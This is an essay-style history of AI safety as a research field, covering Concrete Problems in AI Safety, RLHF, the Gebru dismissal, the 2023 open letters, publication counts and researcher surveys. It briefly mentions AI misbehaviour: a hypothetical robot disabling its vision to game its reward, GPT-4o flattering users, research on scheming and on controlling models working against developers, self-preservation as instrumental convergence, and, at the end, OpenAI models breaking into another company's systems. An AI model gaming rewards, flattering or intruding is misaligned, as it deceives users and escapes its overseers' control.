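In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to give researchers experiments to run, since grants don't help much if nobody knows what to test. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed machine learning systems. They thought that talk of superintelligence often became speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could discuss accidents without it. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

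| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use methods in an office that are safe only in a factory |

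Amodei and colleagues also discussed possible solutions and why they might fail. For example, an engineer could prevent side effects by penalising the robot for any change to the room. But the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. The engineer could instead penalise only differences from how the room would look if the robot had stood still. That works better, though standing still is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy.

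They also proposed experiments. In one, researchers would train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and test it on noisy or accented speech, where existing systems made more mistakes and were usually overconfident about them. The aim was a system whose confidence matched its accuracy, so that it would be correct about nine times in ten when it reported 90% confidence. A student could try this with public data and report a numerical result, which suited a field that judged papers by their scores.

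In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Amodei says that sceptics had disliked the vagueness of long-term risk, and that the paper posed problems a researcher could "sit down and write a paper" on. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worries about long-term risk, praised it. Amodei, who had moved from Google to OpenAI, added that several people had since told him they wanted to work on these problems. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah also wanted to ground the concerns in real machine learning research.

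The change was partly one of naming. Researchers had studied safe exploration and changing data for years, and Amodei and colleagues reviewed that work at length. Amodei also hoped that experiments on small problems would later help with much more capable machines, but there was no guarantee they would. But people who had worked on these questions separately could now present themselves as members of one field. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) notes that AI safety still had no conference of its own, though workshops on it were now regularly held at NeurIPS, ICML and the AAAI conference.

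### How human feedback made safety researchers useful

Companies became much more interested when a method for the oversight problem turned out to improve their products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano, published a way to train a system for a goal that people can recognise but not easily define. It works like this:

1. The system makes two attempts at a task.
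2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each attempt a score.
4. The system practises until its attempts get high scores from the reward model.

If the reward model gives two attempts the scores *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the scores. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without having to write a formula for a good one. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time.

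A helpful answer is also hard to define. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained partly on human feedback to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year it used the same method for ChatGPT. A company that wanted a better product now had a reason to hire people who had studied how to make AI follow human intentions. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast.

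Some people who worried about AI thought this success had done harm. In the online post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, arguing that companies could do nearly as well by having models imitate good examples. A commenter objected that human feedback was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that helped capability research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment.

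The $10 billion is only a guess, and ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in other ways, including a stronger underlying model and a free website that anyone could use. But the commenter was probably right that a method from safety research helped speed up the race. The method also has a safety problem, because a model that learns from people's approval can learn to flatter them, as GPT-4o did in 2025.

### Fairness research gets a conference

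Research on fairness became a specialty in the same years. It gained momentum when AI systems began to cause visible, documented harm, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now known as FAccT, first met in February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented Gender Shades there.

Two conferences on AI ethics began that year. By July 2025, FAccT had published 942 papers and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society had published 833 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*). Researchers who audited products or criticised datasets no longer had to persuade reviewers who were looking for higher benchmark scores. Lawyers and sociologists could publish there too. Companies also hired people who did this kind of research, and at Google, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team on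 ethical AI.

### The dismissal of Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the large language models that Google and its rivals were building. They argued that training such models used a lot of energy, and that developers were collecting too much text from the web to know what was in it, so the models would pick up prejudices. They used the term "stochastic parrot", meaning a parrot that works by chance, for a program that only puts likely words together, and warned that readers would see understanding in its fluent text.

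Managers at Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, gave a scientific reason for the decision. He said the team had left too little time for internal review, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These would be fair comments in a review, but an author can normally add missing references. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. By then more than 2,000 Google employees had signed a protest letter, and Google had also dismissed Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential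 files out of the company.

Gebru's case is fairly strong evidence that Google would not put its name to criticism of a technology central to its business. It doesn't show that companies forbade all critical work, since Google kept other ethics researchers and could not stop the paper from being published. Still, anyone in a similar job could see the risk of doing critical work. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which does not depend on a technology company.

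Companies can also discourage critical work without firing anyone. Transformer reports that from about 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. Comments from outside the research team were mostly about appearances, and some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. This is one anonymous account, but it applies to safety research as much as to ethics. A similar dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

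### Hinton, Bengio and the letters of 2023

In 2009 AI researchers could say that the warnings about AI risk came from outsiders. That became much harder in 2023, when two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, given for deep learning, said they were worried.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest, left Google in May so he could speak freely, though he said the company had acted responsibly. He no longer thought machines would take 30 to 50 years or more to become more intelligent than people. He had come to believe that digital systems might learn in a better way than brains do. If 1,000 copies of a model are each trained on different data, they can share what they learn by copying numbers, while people have to explain things to each other slowly. Language models also seemed to contain far more knowledge than any person has, with far fewer connections than a brain.

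Yoshua Bengio had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years but thought that human-level AI was decades or even a century away. After ChatGPT was released, he thought it might take between a few years and two decades. He concluded that researchers did not yet know how to control such a system, and moved his research towards safety.

Both men changed their minds on the basis of judgement rather than an experiment. The third prizewinner, Yann LeCun, looked at the same models and remained unconvinced. He thought language models were missing too much to lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers would make later systems safe as they built them. Even so, a student who wanted to work on long-term risk could now cite two of the most respected people in the field.

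In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking all developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, but no leading developer paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this statement, which committed them to nothing, although they had not signed the letter that would have stopped their main project. Their signatures made the subject respectable but are weak evidence that the companies were ready to slow down.

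Governments also began to hire safety researchers. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the summit of November 2023. Their staff tested models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning could now do this work for a government as well as for a developer or a university.

### From "safety" to "security" and "action"

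Officials began to avoid the word "safety" in 2025. The French government called its February meeting the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the closing declaration. A few days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

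After their names changed, both bodies kept testing whether models could help with hacking or weapons, and the British one still did research on keeping AI under human control. Work on discrimination, which mattered most to ethics researchers, lost more official support than work on catastrophic risks.

### Training programmes and non-profits

Many safety researchers now enter the field without going through a university department. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs beginners with experienced researchers. It received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer, and is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Others join non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Universities can't easily compete, because a doctoral student in computer science earns roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Some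 researchers expect human-level AI so soon that they see little point in spending months on a journal article.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy and other subjects. The estimate for 2022 was 400, which would mean growth of about 40% a year, but the later count covers more organisations. The numbers for each organisation are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. Readers found that one organisation appeared twice, and thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. One pointed out that OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. Safety research could therefore grow quickly and still become a smaller part of the industry.

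A field that trains its own members can move fast, but outsiders challenge it less. This adds to the danger that its members will think alike, which Ahmed and colleagues saw in their ethnography, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Many of the field's funders have close ties to effective altruism, so an applicant who doubts the movement's priorities has fewer places to seek funding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their evidence so that outsiders can check it, partly because a small group has so much influence on policy.

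### The dispute between ethics and safety researchers

Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws resources away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice", because those people must wait until others have dealt with speculative risks. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and another co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper made a similar complaint about the 2023 pause letter, although it cited their paper. They wanted laws to make companies open about their data and responsible for what their products do.

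Critics add that talk of catastrophe benefits AI companies. A developer warning that its technology could destroy humanity is also advertising how powerful it is. It can then argue that, as a careful company, it should build the technology before a careless one does. Transformer contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which denied that its product was dangerous. Some ethics researchers also object that fears of losing control assume AI works well, when many systems in use fail at their intended tasks. This objection has weakened as models have improved.

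Safety researchers answer that catastrophe should take priority because of its severity and the speed of AI progress. Microsoft could release corrected software after Gender Shades, but nobody could correct a disaster that killed everyone. Even a small probability of such a disaster matters a great deal, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. Capabilities are also improving quickly, while learning to control a very capable system may take years, so waiting for clear evidence could mean starting too late.

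The weak point in this calculation is the probability, which nobody can measure. If it is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the average falls to 8,000 deaths. Without good evidence for the probability, the same arithmetic could justify spending almost any amount on almost any imagined disaster. But critics can't show that the risk is negligible either, and an uncertain risk of this size is a good reason to do some research.

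In experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harm. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is evidence against displacement in public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether funding is displaced. Donors who give money because they fear extinction might not otherwise have paid for fairness research, so their grants may displace little. But the British institute did what ethics researchers had predicted when it left bias aside and concentrated on more extreme dangers.

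### Attempts to find common ground

The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics is less common in research papers than in public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 papers from both fields on how far they dealt with the other field's concerns. It found that 95.4% did not engage seriously with them. Only 32 papers (fewer than 1%) attacked the other field's whole approach. About 1.5% of ethics papers did so, roughly four times the share of safety papers. Another 72 papers put the two sets of concerns side by side without connecting them, and 59 brought them together.

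The scores are approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored some of the papers themselves, they agreed with the language model only moderately. Agreement rose after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the improvement may partly reflect how persuasive those explanations were. Errors in the scores could easily change which papers count as bridges, but probably not the finding that most researchers ignore the other field.

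Some researchers want a broader definition of safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider one that covers any project intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Gender Shades would count as safety research under this definition, but they point out that the definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their own field. *AI Safety for Everyone*, an earlier 2025 paper by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, reviews the published research and finds that much of safety researchers' work has little to do with extinction. It suggests treating AI safety as part of the ordinary work of making technology safe.

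*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) approaches safety through systems engineering, which includes the people and organisations around a machine. It argues that nobody can understand safety in purely technical terms, and adds that other technologies often took decades to develop widely accepted safety practices. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, safety researchers have responded to such criticism by doing more work on governance and whole systems.

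Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't expect the safety and ethics communities to merge, and think some disagreement is useful. They would prefer that both work on shared problems, such as misleading benchmarks, hidden training data and models that nobody can explain. The two fields already overlap most often on human values. Safety researchers know how to train a model on people's preferences, while ethics researchers ask whose preferences those are. If a company pays 40 people in one country to compare answers, its model may reflect those people's tastes in its answers to users everywhere. None of the 59 papers that bridged the two fields dealt with making models robust against attack, although about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field did.

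## What publication counts and surveys of researchers show

In 2025 about one in eight papers at the main AI conferences was mainly about safety or ethics, up from one in twenty in 2020. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, most researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more. But in another survey, very few researchers named human extinction as their biggest worry about AI.

### One paper in eight

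Silva and Oduro made the most detailed count, collecting the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. The study did not cover workshops, journals or company reports.

Language models sorted the papers in two rounds. In the first, a model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, and it put 8,374 papers in those two classes. In the second round, another version of the model rated how central ethics or safety was to each of these papers. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a side issue, which left 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

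| Conference year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Ethics papers grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but their share of all papers stayed between about 5% and 7%. In 2025 it was 6.0%, and safety had just overtaken it. Together, ethics and safety rose from 352 of 6,946 papers (5.1%) in 2020 to 2,495 of 20,160 (12.4%) in 2025.

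The conferences grew so fast that papers on topics other than safety and ethics also increased, from 6,594 in 2020 to 17,665 in 2025. The yearly total rose by 13,214 papers over that period, and safety and ethics papers made up 2,143 of the increase, or roughly one in six.

These counts measure the growth of two specialties. They cannot show whether researchers doing ordinary capability work also began to discuss harm, because Silva and Oduro excluded papers in which harm was a side issue.

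The share of safety papers rose most between 2023 and 2024, and almost as much the next year. Researchers wrote most of the 2024 papers after the release of ChatGPT, which gave them a product that millions of people used and anyone could attack. In 2020, 56% of safety papers were about how models work inside, and 18% were about attacking, defending, restricting or testing them. By 2025 the shares were 33% and 60%. The 2020 percentages come from only 34 papers, but the shift is large enough to suggest that much of the growth came from researchers having something new to study, as well as from greater concern.

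### How far to trust the sorting

To check the results, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family repeat both rounds on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time in the first round, on whether to keep a paper, and 85% of the time in the second, on whether the concern was central.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers passed the second round, and two models that pass most papers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It equals (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the actual agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 in the first round but 0.46 in the second, which implies that chance would have produced about 72% agreement in the second round.

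One of the two researchers also judged 131 cases in which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's own model in 96. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so both models may have made some of the same mistakes, and a figure such as 6.4% is approximate. Such mistakes are much less likely to explain a thirteenfold rise, because the models would have had to make very different mistakes in 2025 than in 2020.

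### How the definition changes the count

Roytburg and Miller, whose study of co-authors found a divide between safety and ethics, used a broader definition of safety. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The search returned 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant, and they used a language model to narrow these to 6,442. The papers they counted as safety include general work on making models robust and explainable, most of which Silva and Oduro put in the reliability class.

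Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both their study and Roytburg and Miller's. They agreed with Roytburg and Miller's label for 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers. They classified another 31% of the safety papers as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. A paper on making an image classifier work in fog could therefore count as safety research in one study but not the other.

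Roytburg and Miller counted both safety and ethics papers, a broader definition than Silva and Oduro's, but found a smaller share, 6.3% of their collection compared with 9.2%. One reason is that a keyword search misses relevant papers that use other words. The studies also covered different conferences, and Roytburg and Miller did not yet have the NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, when safety research was at its peak.

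The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated a lower share, with safety making up about 2% of AI research worldwide between 2017 and 2022. The research it counted includes much applied work that never appears at the leading conferences, and the period ends before the steepest growth. Any estimate of safety's share therefore depends on the years and the kind of publication counted, as well as on the definition of safety research.

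Roytburg and Miller's own checks also make the divide between safety and ethics look less dramatic. They found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and took this as a sign that a few people connect the fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The original result is only slightly higher than chance would produce, because most academic networks have a few very well-connected people.

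They also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by at most five co-authorship links. This was true of 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, modestly lower than the 21.5% found when the labels were assigned at random. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers was lower still, at 15.0%, so part of the distance probably comes from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups.

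### What safety researchers publish

Of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, 72% were about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to follow human intentions. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about the dangers that dominate public warnings and company frameworks. Fourteen dealt with scheming and deception, 11 with tests for dangerous capabilities, two with controlling models that may be working against their developers, and one with biological risk.

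This figure probably understates the work on such dangers. Each paper had only one main topic, so a paper on tricking a model into giving weapons advice would usually count as an attack. Developers also test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results in system cards. But even if the true number were five times as high, it would be only about 6% of safety papers.

Safety researchers have largely adopted the habits of AI research, and they rely heavily on scores that a computer can calculate. Such scores appear in 94% of safety papers, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit a deployed system.

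Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. This comparison is a little unfair, because Silva and Oduro did not count abstracts that mentioned "harmful content" or catastrophic risk but no more specific harm. Still, the safety share hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, while the number of safety papers grew more than thirtyfold.

### The argument about anti-Blackness

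Silva and Oduro collected these figures to support an argument that draws on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he stood for all humanity. They think AI developers repeat this error in their safety work by treating a weapon or an escaped AI as a catastrophe but discrimination against Black people as mere "bias", although racism has shaped and shortened lives on an enormous scale. Most companies' safety frameworks set no threshold for racial harm, though Silva and Oduro mention partial exceptions at Nvidia and Cohere.

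Before looking at the results, the researchers stated what would count against their claim, such as a rise in research on race at the same conferences as safety research. They found no such rise. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in the abstract, and only eight mentioned race. Of the 254 papers on race, three described the harm in the language of safety.

Part of this is due to the classification rules, which normally put a paper on racial bias in a language model in the ethics class, so it could not count as a safety paper. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and rely on other measures, such as where researchers publish work on race. More than half of that work appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Safety researchers could answer that this is a sensible division of labour, with one field studying discrimination and another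 loss of control.

That answer works less well when a safety measure causes the discrimination. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models harmless, worked worse for speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as an ethics problem, but it is also a fault in a safety measure, and engineers who read only safety papers might never hear of it.

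The counts support the claim that safety researchers seldom write about race, but they cannot show why. Silva and Oduro also trace some of the safety movement's ideas to eugenics, the attempt to breed supposedly better people. That is a historical argument, and the study's counts do not depend on it.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues warned that many AI safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. They combined each model's results on capability benchmarks into one score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score across models. On many safety benchmarks, more capable models did better even without extra work to make them safe.

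An invented example with five models shows how this works. Rank 1 is the best.

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness test | Bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* models it equals 1 − 6*S*/(*n*³ − *n*), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. *S* is 2 for the truthfulness test, which gives a correlation of 0.9, and 14 for the bias test, which gives only 0.3. A developer could move up the truthfulness ranking by training a bigger model alone, but that would help much less with bias.

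The TruthfulQA benchmark consists of questions about common misconceptions, so a model that knows more facts tends to score higher. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain in capability as progress on safety. They recommended that safety researchers focus on benchmarks where capability alone does not raise the score.

If more capable models are more truthful, their users benefit, whatever the reason. But developers will make that improvement anyway as they compete, so it is not evidence that they gave up anything for safety. It also does nothing about dangers that grow with capability, such as a model's knowledge of how to make weapons.

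Nobody knows how many of the 2,182 safety papers have this problem. Silva and Oduro tried to limit it by excluding general reliability improvements from their safety class, which is one of the better arguments for their narrow definition.

### Researchers want more priority for safety

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the first, from 2016. In one question, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. It defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities.

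| Survey | Wanted more priority | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | 167 |
| Summer 2022 | 68% | 263 |
| October 2023 | 70% | 1,329 |

The first sample was small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but a rise of 21 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 2022 and 2023 is well within the margin of error. Most of the change in opinion therefore came before ChatGPT and the jump in publications. In the summer of 2022, about two-thirds of researchers wanted more priority for safety, while fewer than 1% of papers met Silva and Oduro's narrow definition of safety research.

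The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose between 2016 and 2023, and the wording of the question makes this result slightly stronger than it looks. The question asked respondents to compare their ideal with the present, so if safety research had grown, someone who was satisfied in 2016 and whose ideal had not changed would have had to choose "less" in 2023.

But people can say that society should do more of something without doing any of it themselves. The 2023 survey also described a problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. This may be why support for safety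 research rose years before many researchers started doing it.

Researchers were also divided about the speed of AI progress. In 2023, 35% of those surveyed said slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress.

### The median that doubled

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. In 2023 the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 5%. In the new round the median was 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

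Opinion probably changed less than this suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Across the three versions of the question, the share of researchers who gave a chance of at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in the new round, which took it past one half.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the fourth round, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 56 years, the exact probability given for extinction deserves little weight, though it is better evidence that many researchers do not rule extinction out.

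### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a team at University College London (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from AI researchers, collected in June and July 2024. Of the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a survey of the British public the year before, the shares were 57% and 28%.

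The UCL team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher sorted the 3,718 answers by hand.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Keeping AI aligned and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

About 126 people, or 3%, named existential risk. The team used 51 categories, which made it hard for any single one to get a large share. Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and loss of human agency would raise the total to 12% at most, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete on its own. Karanam thinks the language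 of existential risk has spread from a small Silicon Valley circle into the mainstream, even though few researchers put it first.

Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. No earlier survey included this question, so this may not be a change. But it conflicts with the field's old habit of leaving responsibility for harm to whoever uses the research. That habit also appears in the open answers. In nearly a quarter of them, researchers blamed some kind of bad or careless use of AI, while many fewer criticised the technology or the companies behind it.

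### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible because the surveys covered different questions. Someone can believe that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, worry most about faked videos because they are already here, and still expect AI to do more good than harm. Many researchers hold such mixed views. In 2023, 68% of AI Impacts respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

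The two surveys produced similar results where their questions overlapped. AI Impacts asked how much concern 11 dangers deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Disinformation was also among the top three when the UCL researchers gave respondents a list of possible harms.

The two teams also surveyed different populations. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, while the UCL team wrote to people who had posted papers in four AI categories of a preprint website. As a result, the UCL group included more people who apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Staff of the companies building the most capable models were a small part of both surveys.

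The UCL team objects that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters, although their expertise is in building AI. The team argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction suggests the idea to them and hides how unsure they are. It also notes that AI Impacts is itself concerned with existential risk. Critics made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part, partly because some questions assumed that someone would build a machine that could outperform people at everything. Margaret Mitchell noted that the survey left out the main ethics conferences.

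Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies in the group's *FAQ* on its methods that policymakers have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that researchers' guesses are worth knowing even if they are unreliable. She also criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for her 2023 survey, and for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

The UCL team invited 99,516 people to take its survey, of whom 7,595 started and 5,318 finished. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Grace's figure of 4.3% counts only the 4,260 responses the team analysed. The team says it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box, which is a normal reason for excluding the rest.

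### Who answers a survey

Even with a 15% response rate, a survey's results can be far off. If 70% of those who responded wanted more priority for safety research, but only 50% of those who didn't respond did, the true share would be 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 50%, or 53%. A bigger sample does not fix this if the same kinds of people still don't respond.

AI Impacts tried to avoid over-representing people already worried about AI risk by paying participants and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few left when they saw questions about extinction. People who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed safety advocates alone did not produce the result. The evidence is weaker for the question on priorities,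 because AI Impacts offers no such comparison for it.

The response rate has also fallen, from about a fifth of those invited in 2016, according to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created*, to 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. Small changes between rounds could therefore come from a change in who replies, but the 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is probably too large for that to explain fully.

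A smaller survey suggests that many researchers have opinions about safety without knowing much of the research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. 63% either did not know the term "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. The term refers to a basic idea in AI safety, that systems with very different goals may all seek things like self-preservation because these help with almost any goal.

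The people who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample was small, and most of the safety researchers in it were fellows of a safety programme.

### Opinion in late 2025 and 2026

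The UCL and AI Impacts surveys were finished by the end of 2024, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to the security incidents of 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is more recent, but it surveyed experts in late 2025, also before the incidents. The 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds and could read each other's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

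The definition of catastrophe here was much wider than in the earlier surveys. It included any loss above $100 billion, even one far short of human extinction, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, though it sounds far more alarming. The panel also included policy advisers and governance specialists, so it is not a sample of AI researchers.

One small poll came after the incidents. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% thought developers should slow down work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping such work. If this is the same poll, more than a tenth of the researchers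 wanted to stop the work altogether.

With 103 people, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points even in a random sample. The 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023 were also answering a question about AI in general, so the two polls do not establish that support for slowing down has grown. About 64% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Most thought the greatest dangers would come from how people might use AI, much as researchers had told O'Donovan and colleagues two years earlier.

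## How the incidents of 2026 led to calls for slower development

Before any of the year's best-known incidents, Anthropic suggested that AI development might need to slow down. In early June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic promised to help build the systems for a credible slowdown but gave no details. OpenAI had published a different view a day earlier, that democratic governments should make the rules and no single company should decide how fast AI advances. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's systems.

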